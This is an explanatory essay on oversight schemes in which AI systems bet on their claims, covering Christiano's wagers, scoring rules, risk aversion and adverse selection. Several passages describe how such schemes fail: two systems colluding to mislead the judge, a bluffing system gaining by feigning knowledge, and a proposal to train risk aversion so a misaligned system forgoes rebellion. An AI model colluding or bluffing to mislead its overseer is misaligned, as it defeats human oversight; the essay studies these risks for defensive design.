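# What an AI system's refusal to bet reveals in oversight schemes that use stakes

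## How bets between AI systems are meant to help an overseer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisor or produce more work than the supervisor can check. Several proposed solutions use bets. The overseer lets an AI system bet on its claims, against either a second AI system or the overseer, and learns from which bets the system accepts and which it refuses. The stake can be money, points, reward during training, or influence over the final answer. A refusal may suggest that the system does not really believe its claim, but people who are quite sure of something also refuse bets, for instance when they suspect that the person offering the bet already knows the outcome. An overseer who relies on stakes needs some way to distinguish these cases.

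The shortage of checking is already visible in software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They also measured human review in the public code repositories of prominent AI developers. Among ordinary contributors' changes with no detectable AI involvement, another person reviewed about 79% in June 2026, much as in early 2024. But over the same period, reviewers' comments fell from about 4 per thousand lines of code to 1.8. For changes with traces of AI authorship, the June figure was 1.4. Comments are a rough proxy for attention, but the pattern suggests that people still approve the work while looking at it less closely. Human code review has become the constraint on output at Anthropic, according to The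 Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The overseer may also lack the knowledge to judge what she reads, so more reviewing hours would not solve the whole problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which a judge, either a person or a language model, questioned a single adviser, a model that argued for an answer. The experimenters assigned that model the wrong answer half the time. Judges made more mistakes with one adviser than when two models argued for opposite answers, the format that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). With human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent has a reason to point out that evidence. Adding a bet gives the overseer a measure of how seriously each side takes its own case, ideally before she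 starts reviewing it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production, so the evidence on such schemes comes from theory and experiment.

### Prices, odds and scores

A bet needs a claim that somebody can eventually settle. For example, a contract might pay $1 if the claim that a certain program contains no security flaw proves true, and nothing otherwise. If an agent gives the claim a probability of p, called its credence, and buys the contract at a price of q dollars, it expects to receive p dollars, so its expected gain is p − q.

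Suppose the agent's credence is 0.7 and the price is 50 cents, or even odds. The agent wins 50 cents with probability 0.7 and loses its stake of 50 cents with probability 0.3, so its expected gain is 20 cents. It breaks even at a price of 70 cents, which matches its credence. At 80 cents it expects to lose 10 cents, so it should refuse. The price can also be written as odds. Betting on a claim at 2:1 means risking 2 to win 1, which is a price of 2/3.

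An overseer can therefore infer the agent's credence from the bets it accepts and refuses. If the agent buys at 0.6 and refuses at 0.8, its credence seems to lie somewhere between. That inference assumes that the agent cares only about its expected winnings. It also assumes, though this is easy to overlook, that the agent's credence doesn't change when a counterparty offers to take the other side of the bet.

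There is also a way to obtain the whole credence in one step. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a reward or a penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule proper if a forecaster can expect no better result than the one she gets by reporting what she really believes, and strictly proper if every other report is worse. The best-known example comes from the US Weather Bureau. There Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing methods of grading forecasts tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out how a forecast would score than to analyse the weather. Brier's remedy was to penalise the squared distance between forecast and outcome. For a yes-or-no claim the penalty,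 in the form now usual, is

(r − x)²

where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) An agent with credence p that reports r expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when r equals p. An agent with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it reports 1. If the penalty were the distance between report and outcome instead of its square, the same agent would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would do better to exaggerate.

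Brier illustrated the score with ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42.

Scoring rules are closely related to bets. Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem of the statistician Mark Schervish which, under mild conditions, breaks any proper score for a yes-or-no claim into a weighted collection of simple decisions, one for each threshold between 0 and 1. The Brier score weights all the thresholds equally, so it is equivalent to having an agent that reports r buy a very small contract at every price up to r and none above it. If the claim is true, these purchases gain r − r²/2 in total; if it is false, they lose r²/2. Apart from a fixed amount that the report cannot change, this payoff is half the Brier penalty with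 the sign reversed. The overseer sets all the prices in advance, whereas in a wager between two AI systems, the other side picks which contracts to offer.

### Betting on what Judy would conclude

The clearest early proposal for using such wagers in oversight is Paul Christiano's essay *Of arguments and wagers* (2014, reposted in 2020). Christiano, who later proposed debate with two other researchers, was thinking about how to delegate decisions to very intelligent machines, but the characters in his example are people. Alice hopes to persuade Judy that a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, and Bob hopes to persuade her of the opposite. Judy has much less time than either of them, lacks their background knowledge, and may not be able to follow the most important considerations.

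Christiano begins with an easier case, in which Judy could reach a verdict if she thought for long enough. Before listening, she offers each side a bet in which the winner of the argument gets $100 and the loser pays $100. If both accept, she hears them out and decides. If either declines, she can treat the case as settled and save her time. The bet is on what Judy will believe after hearing the arguments, not directly on the minimum wage, so it can be settled without waiting for real-world results. The drawback is that a party who expects Judy to reach the wrong verdict should bet on that verdict.

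Even odds give Judy only a coarse signal, so she also asks what odds each side would accept. Suppose both accept 2:1, each risking $100 to win $50. They cannot both have a two-thirds chance of persuading her. Judy can take the other side of both bets, collect $100 from the loser, pay $50 to the winner and keep $50. More generally, if Alice pays a dollars for a contract that pays $1 if Judy sides with her, and Bob pays b dollars for one that pays $1 if she sides with him, Judy earns a + b − 1 dollars whichever way she rules. The money therefore gives her no reason to favour either side.

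At very small stakes such a gap will nearly always appear. Christiano observes that Alice would probably risk ten cents to win one cent whatever she believed, if doing so helped persuade Judy. Accepting a small bet is therefore poor evidence of belief, so Judy has to keep raising the stakes until the two sides' odds converge or the stakes are large enough for the gap to pay for her time. If the odds converge, with Alice willing to pay 0.7 and Bob no more than 0.3, Judy can take 70% as the probability that she would side with Alice, without hearing the argument. If the gap persists, she keeps the difference and hears the argument.

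Alice and Bob have a reason to close the gap themselves, because the money goes to Judy if they don't. In Christiano's example, each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning. If they buy contracts at those prices, they pay $1.20 in total, but exactly one contract will return $1, and Judy keeps the other 20 cents. They would do better to do more research, consult an expert or pay for Judy's opinion on one key point, and then bet at odds that reflect what they have learned.

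### Smaller claims and a budget of attention

Betting on the whole question saves some time at best. Applying the same procedure to the pieces of an argument saves more. Either side may make an intermediate claim at any time, such as a short summary of what a study implies. The other may respond with a counterclaim, perhaps that the study's analysis is so flawed that Judy should ignore it. The two sides can then bet on which statement would serve Judy better as a summary within the original argument. If their odds agree, Judy uses them, and if they differ, the gap between them funds her investigation. If this smaller dispute is still too complicated for her, she breaks it up again.

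Christiano also requires Judy to read each claim as she would have read it at the start, though she may use facts she has learned since. If Bob calls an algorithm "efficient", he cannot win by explaining later that the word has a technical meaning, unless Judy would have understood it that way at the start.

His example is a dispute between two experts over the number of trees in North America, with a judge, Judy, who knows nothing about trees. If both experts know the facts and one of them lies, they can split the total by country, then by region, until they disagree about the trees on a single hill, which Judy can settle. A liar who expects this should not be willing to bet much on the lie. When the experts have different information and neither can persuade the other, the procedure is the same, but Alice expects to win the next round with high probability instead of with certainty.

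In a long argument with many such bets, Christiano replaces dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time, and the initial allocation equals the total time she is willing to spend. A participant who runs out of points can make no more claims and take up no more of her attention. To keep luck from deciding the outcome, he suggests that with N comparable claims, the stake on each should be at most 1/√N of the pool. Gains and losses partly cancel, so over N independent even bets the total typically swings by about √N times a single stake. With a pool of 600 minutes and 100 claims, the limit is 60 points a claim. The bets can then add up to 6,000 points, so ten hours of Judy's time can back claims that would take her a hundred hours to check. If each claim rests on further disputes, this tenfold ratio can grow exponentially.

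The essay leaves many questions open, including how Judy can predict how long a dispute will take her. She needs that estimate before she can say how large a gap between Alice and Bob would pay for her time. Christiano suggests several approaches, including having Alice and Bob bet on the time as well, but doesn't choose among them. He expected that people would eventually try the scheme and find out why it fails.

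### What Judy takes a refusal to mean

The scheme saves time because Judy draws a conclusion from a refusal to bet. When one side declines the $100 deal, Christiano has her declare the case settled. He does not say in whose favour, but the natural reading is that she treats the refusal as a concession and sides with the party who was willing to bet. If she had to investigate every refusal, she would lose most of the time saved.

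The same inference applies implicitly to the smaller claims within an argument. Here, refusing to bet includes leaving a claim unchallenged when a participant could have staked something on challenging it. If Alice summarizes a study and Bob makes no counterclaim, Judy relies on the summary without checking it. She would rely on most of the claims in a long argument this way.

In the discussion beneath the essay, a commenter writing as cousin_it objected that the odds would depend heavily on whether Alice or Bob was richer and could tolerate more risk. Christiano replied that only one of them needs to tolerate a risk equal to the value of Judy's time, and that a sufficiently large budget of minutes would help where this fails. A budget does make the two sides more equal, but it also creates a new reason to stay silent, since a participant who is short of points may let a false claim pass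 to save them for a more important one. The same commenter worried that on questions with more than two answers, Alice and Bob might cooperate to mislead Judy. Christiano conceded much of this, saying that the scheme works if one of the experts advocates for the truth but fails if both want Judy to believe the same falsehood. In that case neither challenges the other, and Judy can't tell from their silence whether the claim is true.

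Another commenter, Sebastian Marshall, raised a problem that would remain even if participants were honest and had ample budgets. He imagined being 99% sure of a proposition and being offered a bet on it at 80:1. At that confidence, risking $80 to win $1 has an expected gain of 19 cents. Marshall would still decline, because someone's willingness to take the other side after careful thought would be evidence that he had made a mistake. He put the chance of a mistake, given such an opponent, at more than 1 in 50, and even at 1 in 50 the bet has an expected loss of 62 cents.

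Alice's refusal can mean that her belief in the claim was weak to begin with, as Judy's rule assumes. It can also mean that her belief was strong but she is being cautious, because Bob's eagerness to bet suggests that he knows something she does not. Both explanations are consistent with the same odds. Very capable machines may differ greatly in what they know, and Judy may have no idea which of them knows more. Bob might know the decisive fact, or he might be bluffing. If Alice declines because she cannot tell which, Judy sees only that Bob was willing to bet and Alice was not.

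## What a refusal shows when the other side knows nothing more

Sebastian Marshall's reason for declining a bet at 99% confidence depended on who was on the other side. That complication doesn't arise if a computer offers Alice contracts on her claim at random prices. Such offers provide no evidence about whether the claim is true, so they give her no reason to change her credence. Judy can then try to infer that credence from which contracts Alice buys and which she declines.

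### Belief as a betting price

The idea that bets measure belief comes from the English philosopher Frank Ramsey, in the essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. In Alan Hájek's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, an agent's credence in a claim is the price at which the agent would either buy or sell a contract on it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call a bet fair for an agent only if the agent is willing to take either side. An agent that buys at 0.6 shows that its credence is at least 0.6, but finding the credence itself requires finding the price at which the agent is equally willing to buy or sell.

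Ramsey also noted that an agent whose prices break the laws of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent would pay 0.4 for a contract on Ann winning an election and 0.4 for one on Ben winning it, but would sell a contract on "Ann or Ben" for 0.6. A bettor can sell the agent the first two contracts for a total of 0.8, buy the third for 0.6, and keep the 0.2 difference whoever wins. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Judy profits from Alice and Bob in much the same way when they are both too optimistic, though in that case the inconsistent prices come from two different people.

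Ramsey considered betting a "fundamentally sound" way to measure belief but knew it had limits. An agent may bet against its real opinion to mislead somebody, and placing a bet can change that opinion. In Hájek's example, someone who bets heavily on sleeping well tonight may lie awake because of the bet.

### How much one refusal rules out

If a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about its expected winnings, declines to buy at a price of q, its credence is at most q. This is often a weak conclusion, because an agent that refuses at 0.9 may have a credence of 0.1 or of 0.89.

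The lower the price Alice refuses, the more her refusal lowers Judy's estimate that the claim is true. Suppose Judy thinks Alice's credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that Alice is well calibrated, so that claims to which she gives 70% turn out true 70% of the time. Before any offer, Judy should put the probability of the claim at 0.5. If Alice then refuses a contract at 0.9, her credence lies between 0 and 0.9, and Judy's estimate falls only to the middle of that range, 0.45. A purchase at 0.9 would have raised it to 0.95. A refusal at 0.5 lowers the estimate to 0.25, and a refusal at 0.1 lowers it to 0.05.

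We can learn little from a refusal unless we know the odds. When one side declines Christiano's $100 deal at even odds, it reveals that it does not consider itself the favourite to persuade Judy. If it declines to risk $2 to win $1, it may still think it will probably win.

### Should listeners hold a refusal against a speaker?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that offers to bet deserve weight in an argument. In *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* on the blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that, all else equal, people who believe something more strongly will bet more on it. He argues that if listeners gave extra respect to claims backed by bets, speakers would make fewer insincere claims and listeners would form more accurate beliefs. Bryan Caplan, an economist whom Hanson persuaded, goes further. "Now I think people who don't bet are knaves," he wrote in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my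 mind* (2016). In *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* on Bet On It, he argued that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about.

Caplan's claim about refusing to bet at all is hard to reconcile with the betting account. A risk-neutral agent with a credence of 0.3 would sell a bet at 0.5, and one with a credence of 0.5 would buy at 0.2. Whatever its credence, such an agent will buy or sell at some price, so low credence cannot explain why someone refuses every bet. They may be ignorant, as Caplan supposes, but they may also have reasons unrelated to the claim being bet on.

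One of Hanson's readers objected in the comments on Overcoming Bias by comparing two people who propose an electronic circuit. The first draws a design and bets that it works, while the second supplies an analysis that others can check. The reader argued that the first may just be spending money to be persuasive, and that even real confidence is weak evidence unless the designer has a good record. Hanson replied that people bet more when they believe more strongly, even if they also want to persuade. He is right about the direction of the effect, but his reply doesn't establish its size.

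Another reader pointed out that even odds, the usual terms of a personal bet, penalise people with unlikely ideas that would be valuable if correct. The same problem could arise in oversight. If an AI system gives a 20% probability to a serious security flaw in a program, Judy would want to hear about it, yet the system should refuse to bet on the flaw at even odds. It would accept the bet at a price of 0.15 for a payout of 1.

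The economist Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan answered that it would mostly tax people who think out loud and then refuse to back down in the face of constructive criticism. In an exchange on Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Cowen also compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team, and said that whom people marry, how much they spend and how they use their time reveal more about what they really think. Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog with Cowen, replied that bets usually, though not necessarily, reveal beliefs, and that they make people state their claims more precisely. Eli Dourado's *Some points on betting* accepted that people have good reasons not to bet, but argued that the prospect of winning should often outweigh them, so a refusal still carries information.

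How much information a refusal provides depends on how often sincere speakers refuse. Suppose 80% of insincere speakers would refuse a certain bet. If only 10% of sincere speakers would refuse it, a refusal divides the odds that the speaker is sincere by eight. If 60% of sincere speakers would refuse it, the odds fall by only a quarter. Hanson lists several social reasons why sincere people refuse, such as a fear of looking greedy, impulsive or confrontational. An AI system should have less reason for such fears in a scheme whose rules invite bets. Other reasons for refusing apply to it just as much as to people.

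### Risk aversion

An agent that dislikes risk may turn down a bet it expects to win. Economists usually describe such an agent with a utility function that flattens as wealth grows, so each extra point is worth less than the one before. The logarithm is a standard choice.

Suppose Alice has 100 points, a credence of 0.7 and logarithmic utility, and the computer offers her an even bet with a stake of 80. She would expect to gain 32 points on average. But she would end up with either 180 points or 20, and her expected utility is

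0.7 × ln 180 + 0.3 × ln 20 ≈ 4.53,

which is less than ln 100 ≈ 4.61, the utility of the points she already has. To her, the gamble is worth about as much as a certain 93 points, so she declines. With a stake of 10 she would accept.

Ramsey's own method allows for this, because it measures the payoffs by their utility instead of in money. If an agent is indifferent between keeping A and a gamble that gives B if the claim is true and C if it is false, its credence is

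(u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u is the agent's utility function. In this example A is 100 points, B is 180 and C is 20, and the formula gives 0.73. Alice would accept the bet only if her credence were at least that high. The same calculation for other stakes at even odds, again with 100 points and logarithmic utility, gives these thresholds:

| Stake | Lowest credence at which she accepts |
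|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.73 |
| 99 | 0.87 |

If Judy assumed that Alice was risk-neutral, she would conclude from each of these refusals that Alice's credence was below 0.5. Alice's refusals also depend on her budget. With 1,000 points instead of 100, she would accept the stake of 80 at a credence of 0.52. This supports the worry, raised by Christiano's commenter cousin_it, that the richer side has an advantage. Christiano's limit on stakes helps because, with 100 claims, it caps each stake at a tenth of the pool, which Alice would accept at a credence of only 0.53. But that figure assumes a single bet. When many bets are open at once, a run of losses could empty the pool, so a risk-averse agent would be more reluctant to bet.

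An agent may also already stand to gain or lose depending on whether the claim is true. The physicist Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes, the subject of much of his research. A commenter on *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* explained the bet as a kind of insurance, with the winnings to console him if his research turned out to be about nothing. Such exposure can also make an agent refuse to bet on a claim it believes. Suppose Alice has 100 points and will lose 50 of them if the claim is false, whether or not she bets. She then needs a credence of 0.70, instead of 0.53, before she will stake another 10 on the claim. A debater whose reward already depends on winning could be in this position.

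Whether AI systems are risk-averse depends on how developers train them. Training that rewards a model in direct proportion to its points favours policies that win the most points on average, which pushes the model towards risk neutrality. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes doing the opposite for safety reasons. Its idea is to train AI systems to prefer, say, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because a misaligned system with that attitude would rather take a modest, reliable payment than gamble on a rebellion that might fail. The proposal favours utility functions of the form

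u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. An even bet with a stake of s is then acceptable only at a credence of at least 1/(1 + e^(−αs)). With α = 0.01 per dollar, the proposal's running example, the system would need a credence of 0.73 to accept Christiano's $100 deal. At the much smaller α of 0.000001, which the proposal also considers, the threshold is practically 0.5.

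Such training would therefore make refusals at substantial stakes less informative about what the system believes. But the threshold for this utility function does not depend on the system's wealth, so an overseer who knew α could correct for it. According to the proposal, real systems would probably match such a function only loosely.

### Stakes too small to be worth the trouble

De Finetti's answer to risk aversion was to keep the prizes small but, as Ramsey saw, people may not bother about trifles. The economist Scott Sumner described such a case on Econlib in December 2024. Before that year's US presidential election, Sumner gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning, while betting markets put it at 60 to 65%. By his estimate, a $50 stake at a price of 0.65 had an expected profit of about $7.70. Sumner did not bet, because learning how the markets worked and setting up an account was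 too much trouble for so little money.

Suppose an agent with credence p in a claim can buy n contracts at a price of q points each, and each contract pays one point if the claim is true. If betting also takes effort worth c points, the agent should buy only when n(p − q) is greater than c, so a refusal shows only that p is at most q + c/n. For example, an AI system that can buy 10 contracts at 0.5 points each, but would use up 3 points' worth of its budget preparing to defend the claim, will decline at any credence below 0.8.

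Raising the stakes reduces this problem but makes risk aversion matter more. Accepting a bet is also weaker evidence when the stakes are small, as Christiano noted. Judy therefore needs stakes that are worth the agent's effort but small compared with its budget, and such stakes may not exist.

### When the agent has no single price

The betting account assumes that an agent always has one price at which it would switch from buying to selling. De Finetti required this, so an agent unwilling to buy at some price had to be willing to sell at it. Cedric Smith questioned this requirement in 1961, and Peter Walley built a full theory without it in 1991, as Seamus Bradley recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. In Walley's theory, an agent will buy a contract for at most its lower price and sell one for at least its upper price, and it will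 do neither at prices in between.

Someone who knows almost nothing about a claim might have a lower price of 0.1 and an upper price of 0.8. A single number such as 0.45 would overstate their knowledge. Truman Bewley gives a related account in *Knightian Decision Theory*, where he assumes that people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo, and allows that they may have no preference either way between some options. Refusing is then the default, so a refusal does not show that the agent thinks the claim unlikely. An agent with a lower price of 0.55 and an upper price of 0.95 would refuse to buy at 0.6, even though most of the probabilities it takes seriously are higher than that.

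A pair of bets makes this kind of caution look irrational. Philosophy, et cetera's *Combining Bets* (2008) describes a person who is offered two bets on a claim and has no idea whether it is true. The first bet pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the second reverses these payoffs. Refusing either bet alone seems reasonable, but refusing both gives up a certain $5, because one bet must win $15 and the other lose $10.

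Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a pair of bets like this to argue against imprecise credences. The agent receives the two offers one after the other and knows in advance that both are coming. A risk-neutral agent with a single credence would refuse the first bet only if that credence were below 0.4, and the second only if it were above 0.6, so it could never refuse both. An agent with prices of 0.1 and 0.8 has grounds to refuse each. Elga concluded that a perfectly rational agent always has sharp credences.

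Defenders of imprecise credences have replied that the fault may lie in how the agent decides, not in its credences. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) offers a rule that gives the right answer in Elga's case, but also constructs a more elaborate sequence of bets that is harder to handle. Chandler argued that Elga's principle is too strong, and that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version.

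An overseer doesn't have to settle this dispute, since real agents may lack a sharp price whether or not they ought to have one. She can still take from it that refusing both sides of a bet means something different from refusing one side. If a system will neither buy nor sell at 0.5, she would be wrong to conclude that its credence is low. The system may have little evidence, it may be avoiding risk, or, when a person or another AI system makes the offers, it may suspect that the other side knows more.

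### Doubts about payment

A contract is worth less if the winner may not get the money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek mentions the objection that a fair price measures the probability that the claim is true and the prize will arrive, which may be much lower than the probability of the claim alone. If an agent has credence p in the claim, pays for its contract in advance, and thinks a winner has a probability t of collecting, it should pay at most p × t. If p is 0.9 and t is 0.7, that is 0.63. In an extreme case, a man placed a bet before the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, though he could not then have collected the money.

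Sumner had this worry about bets with strangers. He knew that he would pay if he lost, but not that they would, so he thought the terms favoured them. AI systems may have better grounds for doubt, since the developer who promises the payment also controls the system and the records. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a case where a system sees only a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. Even if it were certain of a claim, the system should not pay more than 0.51 for a contract on it. The proposal suggests promising small sums and building a long record of paying them. The problem is smaller during training, because the training process applies the reward automatically.

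### Betting on the verdict instead of the claim

Even when payment is certain, a bet pays on the event that settles it, and that event may not show whether the claim is true. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to settle public debates* (2016) describes a wager on the unemployment rate. Cowen pointed out afterwards that the rate had fallen but the share of people in work had barely moved, and he considered himself the real winner. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on the prices of five metals ten years later, to test whether the world was running out of resources. Simon won clearly, but Ehrlich dismissed the result, and he might well have won with a different starting year.

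In Christiano's scheme the settling event is Judy's verdict. Suppose that Alice's credence in her claim is 0.9, but that Judy is a poor judge of the subject. If the claim is true she finds for it 60% of the time, and if it is false she still does so 50% of the time. Alice's chance of winning is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59.

At 2:1, a price of 2/3, she would risk $100 to win $50 and expect to lose $11.50, so she is right to decline even though she is 90% sure of the claim.

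Judy would learn nothing at all from this refusal. Even if Alice were certain of the claim, her chance of winning would be only 0.6, so she would refuse at 2/3 whatever she believed. At any price below 0.5 she would accept whatever she believed, including when she was sure that the claim was false. Only prices between 0.5 and 0.6 separate confident agents from doubtful ones. More generally, if Judy finds for true claims with probability a and for false ones with a lower probability b, a risk-neutral agent declines at a price of q when its credence is below

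(q − b) / (a − b).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, declining the bet at 0.55 shows a credence below 0.5. With a better judge, winning the bet depends more on whether the claim is true. If Judy found for 90% of true claims and only 20% of false ones, Alice's chance of winning would be 0.83, and she would accept the 2:1 bet.

Judy can use this formula only if she knows how reliable her verdicts are, and the less reliable they are, the more precisely she has to know their reliability. Suppose she finds that Alice will pay up to 0.59. With the correct values of a and b, she would infer a credence of 0.9. If she took a to be 0.62, two percentage points too high, she would infer 0.75.

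## Why a confident agent declines to bet against someone who may know the answer

A computer's offer of a contract at a random price gives Alice no reason to doubt her claim, but an offer from Bob might. Suppose Bob can take the other side of her bets, and Alice thinks there is a chance λ that he already knows whether her claim is true. If he knows, he bets against her only when the claim is false. If he doesn't know, he always bets against her, perhaps because he enjoys betting or hopes to impress Judy by seeming confident.

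Suppose Alice makes 100 claims with a credence of 0.7 in each, and λ is 0.5. If she is well calibrated, about 70 of the claims are true and 30 are false. Bob bets against all 30 false claims, whether or not he knows the answer. He also bets against 35 of the 70 true claims, because he knows the answer to only half of them. Alice therefore wins 35 of 65 bets, or 54%. Her win rate is below 70% because Bob avoided half of the bets she would have won.

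Economists call this adverse selection: the bets that go ahead are mostly the ones that are bad for the less informed side. In general, the claim is true and Bob bets against it with probability p(1 − λ), and it is false and he bets against it with probability 1 − p. If Bob takes the bet, the probability that the claim is true is therefore

p(1 − λ) / (1 − pλ).

Alice should buy at a price of q only if this is at least q, which means that her original credence must satisfy

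p ≥ q / (1 − λ(1 − q)).

It is easier to see what is happening in terms of odds. Bob's willingness to bet multiplies the odds on the claim by 1 − λ, so with λ = 0.5 Alice's odds of 7:3 fall to 3.5:3. At even odds, the credence she needs rises quickly with the chance that Bob knows:

| Chance that Bob knows (λ) | Lowest credence at which Alice buys at even odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
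| 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

Alice can refuse without losing any confidence in her claim. Suppose she and Bob must decide simultaneously whether to bet at a price of 0.6. Her credence is still 0.7, but the bet goes ahead only if Bob accepts too. Over the 100 claims, she would win 40 cents on 35 bets and lose 60 cents on 30, losing $4 in total, so she refuses. If Bob instead announces first that he accepts, her credence falls to 0.54 and she refuses for the same reason.

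Sebastian Marshall's refusal to bet at 80:1 fits this model. At 99% confidence, a chance λ of about 19% that the other person knows the answer is enough to make him decline. He put the chance that he was wrong at more than 1 in 50, which corresponds to a λ of more than a half.

### One credence, two prices

The same reasoning applies when Alice sells a contract on her claim. If Bob knows the answer, he buys only when the claim is true, so his willingness to buy raises the probability of the claim to

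p / (1 − λ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, Alice will buy at prices up to 0.54, sell at 0.82 or above, and do neither in between. If λ were 0.9, she would buy only up to 0.19 and sell only from 0.96.

Walley's cautious agents also have different buying and selling prices, but this is because they don't have a single credence. Alice's credence is exactly 0.7, and the gap between her prices would disappear if she were sure that Bob knew nothing. Walley's agents would still have a gap even if a computer made the offers at random.

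De Finetti's definition of credence leaves no room for such a gap, but he knew about this difficulty. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, points out that de Finetti added a footnote in 1964 conceding that the people who accept an agent's bets may have better information than the agent, or may even know the outcome. Morris also quotes a textbook's example of someone who announces a 95% chance of rain in a room full of meteorologists, who all rush to bet against it. Most people would then want to reconsider the 95%.

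### What Judy can learn from the refusal

Suppose Judy knows that Alice's credence is either 0.9 or 0.4, and watches whether Alice will bet against Bob at even odds. If λ is 0.5, Alice needs a credence of about 0.67 to accept. She accepts at 0.9 and refuses at 0.4, so Judy can infer her credence from her choice. If λ is 0.95, Alice needs a credence of just over 0.95, so she refuses in both cases and Judy cannot tell which credence she has. This happens whenever λ is above 8/9, because a credence of 0.9 is then too low for Alice to accept.

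Judy could try a lower price. At λ = 0.95, the confident Alice would pay up to 0.31 and the doubtful one only 0.03, so an offer at 0.2 would tell them apart. But this works only if Bob is willing to sell at 0.2 even when he doesn't know the answer and the contract may well be worth much more. At λ = 1, no price works, because Alice would lose every bet that Bob accepted.

Judy may learn a lot from Bob even when she learns nothing from Alice's refusal. Suppose Judy considers Alice's two possible credences equally likely. If Alice is well calibrated, the claim has a probability of 0.65. If Bob knows the answer 95% of the time, his willingness to bet against the claim lowers that probability to less than 0.09. Judy would usually be right to side with him, as Christiano's rule suggests, but because of his bet rather than any doubt Alice had shown.

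The rule goes wrong when Alice overestimates Bob. Suppose she thinks λ is 0.95, but Bob knows nothing and bets against every claim. Alice refuses to bet whatever she believes, so neither her refusal nor Bob's willingness is evidence about the claim, and Judy rules against claims that are true 65% of the time. Bob therefore gains by appearing to know more than he does.

### Used cars, share dealers and bookmakers

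The best-known account of adverse selection is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Sellers know how good their cars are, but buyers don't. In Akerlof's example, buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the cars' values to their owners range evenly from $0 to $2,000. At a price of $1,000, only the owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers refuse. If the price falls, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and at every price the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer.

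A buyer in this market may think the average used car is worth $1,500 to her and still refuse to pay $1,000 for one. Someone who took her refusal as a sign of a low opinion of used cars would be making the same mistake as Judy.

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, applied this idea to a dealer in shares. Dealers quote one price for buying and a higher one for selling, and the difference is the bid-ask spread. Glosten and Milgrom showed that this spread, which had usually been explained by the dealer's costs, would exist even if the dealer had no costs and made no profit, because some customers know more than the dealer.

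In their example, a share is equally likely to be worth $1 or $11. If no customer has inside information, the dealer can buy and sell at $6. If a tenth of the customers know the true value and the rest trade for reasons of their own, such as a need for cash, the dealer must sell at $6.50 and buy at $5.50 to break even. If a fifth are insiders, the prices are $7 and $5. The selling price equals what the dealer will think the share is worth after seeing a customer buy it, just as Alice's buying price equals her credence after Bob has agreed to bet.

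The dealer can keep trading because the uninformed customers' losses pay for the insiders' gains. If a wide spread drives those customers away, trading can stop. Glosten and Milgrom also consider customers who buy less as the price rises and stop buying at twice the share's expected value. If the share has only a 10% chance of being worth $11, and 30% of customers are insiders, the dealer can't break even at any selling price. They call this the same problem as Akerlof's. Once trading stops, it tends not to restart, because the insiders no longer reveal what they know by trading.

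When Bob doesn't know the answer, he acts like the uninformed customers. He sells Alice contracts worth 0.7 on average for 0.54, and only these sales let her bet without expecting to lose money. If he bet only when he knew the answer, Alice would have to refuse at every price.

The economist Hyun Song Shin studied bookmakers in British horse racing, who may face customers with inside information about a horse. According to Morris, Shin found that the spread is larger for unlikely winners, because a willingness to back an outsider conveys more information than a willingness to back the favourite. The λ model gives a similar result. At λ = 0.5, an agent with a credence of 0.8 in a claim will sell a contract on it for 0.89, which is 11% more than its credence. An agent with a credence of 0.05 needs 0.095, which is almost twice its credence.

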